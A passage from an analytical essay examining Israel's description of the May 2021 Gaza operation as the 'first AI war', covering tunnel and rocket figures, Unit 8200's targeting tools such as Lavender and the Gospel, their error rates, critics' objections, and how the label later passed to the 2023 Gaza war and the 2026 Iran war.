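Military sources had told Ahronheim that they knew almost everything about the Metro. *Israel destroyed 100 km of Hamas tunnels and killed 25 top operatives* (Shoval, 2021) cites Zilberman's report on 21 May that the army had destroyed about 100 kilometres of it. An officer quoted in Middle East Forum's *Understanding Israel’s Destruction of Hamas’ “Metro”* called the destruction a strategic defeat that had set Hamas back many years. By mid-June, the army's own summary, *Operation Guardian of the Walls* (IDF, 2021), mentioned only that it had struck "many kilometers".

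The main attack went wrong for reasons unrelated to mapping. Al-Monitor's *No victory picture for Israel in Gaza* (2021) describes a plan to make Hamas believe that a ground invasion was imminent, so that its fighters would rush into the tunnels, where Israel could bury them. On the night of 13 to 14 May the army spread the rumours and its spokesman hinted at an invasion. Hamas's leaders did not believe that Israel would risk its soldiers so early, and only a few dozen fighters went underground instead of hundreds. Kochavi argued that the strikes had still deprived Hamas of its refuge. That defence is reasonable if the damage was as extensive as the army thought.

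Yahya Sinwar disputed the Israeli account. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas's Sinwar*, he claimed that Hamas had more than 500 kilometres of tunnels, that Israel had damaged less than 5 percent of them, or about 25 kilometres, and that repairs would take a few days. That is a quarter of the Israeli figure for the damage. Sinwar had every reason to boast, but later Israeli estimates of the network's length came closer to his number than anyone in the army seems to have expected. In January 2024 Goldman, Bergman and colleagues reported in *Scope and quality of Gaza tunnels awe Israelis* that senior defence officials put the network at 350 to 450 miles (roughly 560 to 720 kilometres), up from 250 miles a month earlier. Hamas had two and a half years to dig after the 2021 war, so these lengths do not prove that the 2021 map was wrong. But a rise of at least 40 percent in a month suggests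 that the army's knowledge of the network had never been close to complete.

The army has largely conceded the point about the damage. A senior intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post in November 2023 that its tactics against tunnels in May 2021 had been only partly successful. The army's inquiry into the failures before 7 October 2023 concluded that Israel had mistakenly believed it had countered Hamas's tunnelling, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). The same inquiry found that Hamas had considered launching its attack on southern Israel as early as May 2021 and that Israeli military intelligence did not know of the plan, according to the German broadcaster DW.

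Blaming AI for much of this would be unfair. The map came from years of surveillance, the failed ruse was a human decision, and no official claimed that software had assessed the damage afterwards. But the army listed the tunnel map among the achievements of an AI war, so any check of that claim has to include the map.

### Rockets and the length of the fighting

The rocket crews kept firing until shortly before the ceasefire, according to the Meir Amit center's summary, which suggests that faster targeting had not crippled them. They averaged about 390 launches a day, well above any earlier round. The Washington Institute gives 29 a day for 2008–09 and 187 a day for 2012. But it also notes that the barrages against Tel Aviv were heaviest in the first week, which may mean that Israeli strikes were having an effect, or that Hamas was saving its long-range rockets.

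The rocket stockpile is easier to check. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF needs to focus on rockets not tunnels* reports that the two groups began with an estimated 14,000 rockets, fired more than 4,360 rockets and mortars, and had about 10,000 rockets left. Subtracting the number fired from the initial stockpile gives about 9,600, which leaves practically no room for rockets that Israel destroyed on the ground, despite some 570 air strikes on rockets and launchers. These are round numbers, and an error of a thousand either way would change that conclusion. Still, the newspaper reports that the army would have preferred more success against the arsenal. Few rockets killed anyone in Israel, mainly because Iron Dome intercepted about 90 percent of those heading for populated areas.

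The Israeli political scientist Hanan Shai reaches a harsher conclusion in *Did the Gaza operation achieve its political goal?* He praises the "unprecedented success" in finding and destroying targets but points out that the army did not eliminate the rockets, the gravest threat to Israeli towns. He argues that the method was at fault, because working through a list of targets takes time and gives no way of knowing when the fighting will end, whereas the older doctrine aimed to remove the main threat quickly and seize some ground. By this argument, a faster supply of targets could prolong a war, since the army would never have to stop for lack of anything to bomb.

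The army believed that AI had shortened the fighting. The 2021 operation lasted 11 days, compared with 50 in 2014 and 22 in 2008–09, but the 2012 operation lasted only eight, seven years before the Targets Center existed. Muhammad al-Hindi, a leader of Islamic Jihad, claimed that Israel had agreed to the 2021 ceasefire because it had run out of targets. Kochavi's figures contradict this, since they indicate that hundreds of new targets had not been attacked, but neither man offered evidence. The army has not explained how faster targeting changed either side's decision to stop, which it would need to do to show that AI shortened the operation at all.

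Yoav came closest to tying a battlefield result to the software. He said data science and AI had enabled the army to target at least one Hamas commander of a missile squad and one of its anti-tank missile units. He also said the platforms "go crazy with a lot of edge cases during wartime" and that his people had updated the systems 150 times in ten days. His account is believable and more candid than most of what officers said in public about these tools. But he cited only two successes in a campaign of 1,500 targets, and he did not identify the commanders or say whether the strikes killed them.

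## What emerged after October 2023, and how the label moved to later wars

In his February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, Colonel Yoav also explained how one of the 2021 tools worked, in more detail than any officer had given during the fighting. The explanation drew wide attention only in April 2024, when The Guardian reported it. Abraham's investigation in +972 had revealed Lavender that month, a system that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

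### From known members to new suspects

Yoav described a tool that can "locate dangerous people" from a list of people the army has already incriminated, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. He said it took seconds to do a search that had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. Human Rights Watch, in a 2024 question-and-answer document on Israel's digital tools, adds that by his account the army first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. The organisation identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on a few known members of a group and a large population whose status is unknown.

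The Jerusalem Post quoted Yoav's summary of the steps. The unit starts with a group of known members, and the software identifies their close personal connections. The software calculates "relevant features", meaning measurable facts about each person, and then ranks people. The unit sets a threshold for who deserves attention, and intelligence officers' feedback on the results goes back into the algorithm. People familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald reprinted, that a person's score could rise for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phones and addresses, or appearing in Hamas files.

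This method has no set of confirmed civilians to learn from. Most people who are not on the list are civilians, but some are members whom nobody has found yet. A common solution is to train the software to predict whether a person is on the list, which is known, and then correct the result. Suppose the list contains a share *c* of all members. If it is a random sample of them, a person's chance of being on the list equals their chance of being a member multiplied by *c*, so dividing by *c* gives the chance of membership. If a quarter of all members are on the list, someone who looks 10 percent likely to be on it is 40 percent likely to be a member.

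It is not publicly known whether Unit 8200 made this correction. It would be hard to get right, because an intelligence service's list is not a random sample. The service knows most about members who are senior, careless with their phones or close to someone it already watches, and the software will tend to find more people like them.

Even accurate software can produce mostly false matches when the group it is meant to find is rare. The numbers in this illustration are invented and do not describe Gaza or any real system. In a population of one million, 10,000 people are undiscovered members of an armed group. At a low threshold, the software flags 90 percent of the members and 5 percent of the civilians. At a high threshold, it flags 50 percent of the members and 0.1 percent of the civilians.

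| Invented case | People searched | Members flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, whole population | 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| High threshold, whole population | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 990 | 17% |
| Low threshold, close circles only | 100,000, including 8,000 members | 7,200 | 4,600 | 39% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the mistakes but misses 4,000 members whom the low threshold would have found, so an army that wants more targets has a reason to lower it. Starting from members' close circles also helps, because members are more common there. But the last row understates the mistakes because it keeps the error rate for civilians at 5 percent. A member's brother, neighbour or employer shares many of that member's contacts and is easier to mistake for a member than a stranger is.

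The number of remaining mistakes that the human check removes depends on what the officer looks at. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. In the invented low-threshold case, that check would reduce the civilian share only from 85 to 73 percent if all the members were men and half of the wrongly flagged civilians were women. Abraham's sources put Lavender's actual error rate much lower, at about 10 percent. If they meant that one in ten of the people it marked did not belong to an armed group, it wrongly marked about 3,700 of 37,000 people.

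None of this shows that officers spent 20 seconds on a name in 2021. The Washington Post reported that at the start of the 2023 war, the army cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. The stricter rule presumably applied in May 2021, when officers also had far fewer new targets to check.

Yoav's remarks about edge cases and 150 updates in ten days suggest another difficulty. Edge cases are situations the designers did not plan for, and war produces many of them because people flee their homes, borrow phones and stop following their routines. Some of those changes resemble the behaviour that raised a person's Lavender score. The team was evidently paying attention, but at fifteen updates a day it had little time to test whether a change had moved the wrong people above the threshold. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces'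 Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication of any process for correcting such a model while it is in use. Yoav's account of officers' feedback is some evidence of such a process, unless most of the 150 updates were ordinary software repairs.

### Which tool it was, and what the army denies

Human Rights Watch believes Yoav was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Legal scholars writing for the Lieber Institute cite his 2021 example in discussing the Gospel. Both could be right, because The Washington Post reports that estimates from Lavender and other algorithms fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query. The newspaper's sources date Lavender's development to 2020. If they are correct, the army probably had software for scoring people during the May 2021 fighting, although neither Ahronheim nor the officers she quoted mentioned any.

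The talk is also the best evidence that the army used machine learning in that campaign at all. Much of what the army presented in 2021, such as the tunnel map, could have come from good databases and hard work. But the talk described a system that ranks people by their resemblance to known examples and adjusts itself after feedback, which is machine learning by any ordinary definition.

This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's April 2024 reply to The Guardian's questions about Lavender. The IDF denied having any AI that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported the denial and said it could not verify the accounts of Abraham's unnamed officers. Yoav, however, was a serving commander speaking in public, and he said his unit was operating the tool at the time. The IDF also denied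 having AI that makes predictions, and a ranking by likely membership is a prediction, even if, as the army might argue, the software only ranks people and an analyst "identifies" them.

In its current public statement, updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF denies that the Gospel and Lavender use AI to select targets autonomously. It does not repeat its earlier, broader denial about prediction. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" and says that analysts cannot identify someone as a terrorist solely because they appear in it. This leaves open the possibility that a score is one piece of evidence among several.

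The army does not call either tool AI anywhere in the statement, using "data technologies" and "big data processing" instead. In 2021 its officers had presented AI as central to their success, but by 2024 the term had become part of an accusation. Either the officers exaggerated in 2021 or the army has since become reluctant to use the term. Yoav's talk makes the second explanation more likely for the tool he described, but it does not settle the question for the Gospel.

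### The dispute inside Unit 8200

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously. They described the Gospel as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. This is a more believable measure of speed than most of the target counts, because it compares the same task done with and without the tools.

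The investigation is weaker on the 2021 war itself, which it misdates to June. It also attributes 450 targets in that war to data science, citing a Unit 8200 commander's talk at Tel Aviv University. This is evidently Yoav's talk, but The Jerusalem Post and Israel Defense both reported 200 targets from it.

Several officers had long worried about the quality of the results. An audit found one language tool less accurate than a human officer, and some of the Arabic software failed to understand important slang. An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, something the officers of 2021 had not made clear. But the reports that senior commanders received did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, and one former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew.

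The army requires independent sources for its targets, but two reports that agree amount to one source if both came from software working on the same intercepted calls. A commander could not have known from the reports that they shared a source.

The IDF told the newspaper it was "off the mark" to claim that its AI endangers lives. It said that better tools for compiling information make the process more accurate and have, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians. An intelligence official added that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. Neither statement addresses the complaint about the reports, which the army could answer by publishing its audits or the share of recommendations that analysts reject.

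### Two kinds of criticism

Some critics think the tools work badly. Human Rights Watch argues that positive-unlabelled learning is unfit for deciding whom an army may lawfully attack, because the algorithm's criteria come from patterns in surveillance data, while the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output despite contrary evidence. These objections are stronger where officers treat a score as proof than where analysts use it only to choose which file to open. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that it could not document when, where or how much the army used the tools. Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* finds it increasingly convincing that the technology falls short of the hype, and dates the first visible flaws to 2021.

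In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published by +972 on 30 November, Ben Daniel (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint. Ben Daniel, who calls the later war a genocide, argues that AI made killing on that scale possible by producing targets faster than anyone could judge them. On this argument, a more accurate system would not help, because precision encourages an army to strike more often. The laws of war apply to one attack at a time, so thousands of strikes can be approved separately without anyone assessing them as a whole.

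In the earlier RUSI commentary, Sylvia doubted that the Gospel was as sophisticated or autonomous as the press had reported. The Washington Post's later account partly supports this, since analysts still vetted the recommendations. But it also describes software that combined many kinds of data and delivered coordinates, which is more than Sylvia thought likely. Sylvia was not defending the bombing. If people generated and approved every target, they killed those civilians knowingly, and blaming the software would excuse them. Ben Daniel would presumably agree about the intent but disagree about whether the army could have acted on it without AI.

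Ben Daniel also reports a cabinet exchange from about 48 hours into the later war. Halevi, by then chief of staff, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, as many as in all eleven days of 2021. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. At the rate of 100 a day that Kochavi claimed for 2021, analysts could have produced that many in 50 days, and the Targets Center had by then existed for more than four years. This strengthens the suspicion that the rate was a wartime peak or included unapproved recommendations. The shortage did not last long. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

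### The surprise of 7 October

Two former senior commanders told The Washington Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason Hamas was able to surprise Israel on 7 October 2023. Under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. By the day of the attack, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice as many as a decade earlier. Low-level analysts had once been free to take warnings directly to their bosses' superiors, but the former commanders said this had become less common. They said an experienced analyst who had exposed Hamas's plans to cross the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

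Some of these critics may have lost out in the reorganisation. Their own example shows that the army had the crucial information and that a person had recognised it, so the failure looks more like one of command than of software. Sariel's defenders could add that the growth in engineers began long before he took over. Still, a unit that gets rid of its Arabic speakers and its sceptics has fewer people who might notice that a confident assessment is wrong.

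Israel's failure to foresee the 7 October attack does not show that the Gospel performed badly in May 2021. The software then had to find launchers, commanders and buildings belonging to an enemy that was already fighting. Foreseeing a surprise attack requires judging an enemy's intentions, and a tool could do the first job well and still be useless for the second.

The 7 October attack does count against the army's broader confidence in 2021. Blaise Misztal, vice-president for policy at JINSA, whom the army briefed on its AI that year, recalled that officers believed their sensors gave them "a very good picture" of what was happening inside Gaza. Alchemist is a harder case because it was meant to warn of attacks. The Jerusalem Post wrote in 2025 that the army's AI-based intelligence system had not functioned as expected on 7 October, but did not name the system.

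### The label moves on

Misztal also provides the best evidence that the "AI war" label came from the top of the army. Ahronheim had named nobody who used it, but according to Misztal, "the world's first AI war" was all that the senior commanders wanted to talk about after the fighting. JINSA is sympathetic to Israel, so there is little reason to suspect Misztal of inventing this to embarrass the army.

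The label soon moved to the army's next war in Gaza. Early in 2024 The Jerusalem Post reported that top defence officials had called the 2021 operation the first AI war, but added that its advances "paled in comparison" with the current use of AI. Colonel S. had said that the army could now add targets faster than it struck them.

Ynetnews' *IDF expands use of artificial intelligence in Gaza war against Hamas* described the war that began in October 2023 as the army's first opportunity to use AI tools in combat. In May 2021, the same outlet had quoted an official who called that month's operation an AI war. The articles conflict less than they appear to, because the later one is about the army's communications and computing branch, while the Gospel came from intelligence. The new software calculated where rocket crews would set up near the border, and the army used its predictions to hit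 crews at least twice. But the army had already tried to predict rocket launches in 2014 and had given field commanders Alchemist in 2021, so it is unclear what was new apart from the branch.

In September 2025 a former senior officer who had helped to design the army's digital transformation told The Jerusalem Post that the current war, in which he included Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran, was the first AI war. The newspaper pointed out that the IDF had said the same about the 2021 operation. He said that on some days the army had 400 new targets and hit half of them the same day, compared with 50 to 100 new targets in the whole of 2009. Kochavi had made almost the same comparison for 2021, and had also said that the army attacked half of the new targets.

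The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and within weeks the label had moved again, to this war. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* called it "the first artificial intelligence war", on the grounds that the world's strongest military was now embracing the technology. The New Statesman used the phrase as the headline of an interview, *Nina Schick* (O'Reilly, 2026). *The First AI War*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, qualified the label slightly, referring to "the first full-scale 'AI war'".

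The case for applying the label again rested largely on strike counts. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House's figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel's figures work out to about 430 a day for the first 35 days in Gaza in 2023 and about 140 a day for the 2021 operation. Nobody has shown that these armies count targets the same way, and the number of aircraft and bombs available affects the totals at least as much as software does.

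By November 2026 the Iran war had not produced a decisive result. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The general who told Kochavi that AI does not win wars had made much the same point before 2021.

### What "first" could mean

If "first AI war" means the first war in which an army used machine learning to help find targets, the 2021 claim is false. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, and American forces in the Middle East were using its software by the end of that year. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says that the Iran war was not the first to involve AI systems, and treats the war as a sign that AI-supported targeting is becoming normal.

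A more defensible meaning of "first AI war" is the first war in which AI was central. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) cites analysts who consider the Iran war one of the first in which AI had "a central rather than a supporting role". Maven's early use does not refute a claim of this kind for 2021, because labelling objects in video is a smaller job than recommending targets across a whole campaign. But nobody has said how central AI must be, so each war that uses more AI than the last can be called the first. Possible tests include what share of the targets would have been missing without the software and how the fighting would have gone differently, but the Israeli army has published neither answer for 2021.

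The unnamed intelligence officer in Ahronheim's article compared the 2021 operation only with the Israeli army's own earlier campaigns, so Project Maven, an American program, doesn't contradict the officer's claim. It does complicate the later claim that the 2026 Iran war was the first AI war. The Maven Smart System, the software most often credited in that war, grew out of Project Maven, which was already four years old when Israel announced its AI war in 2021.
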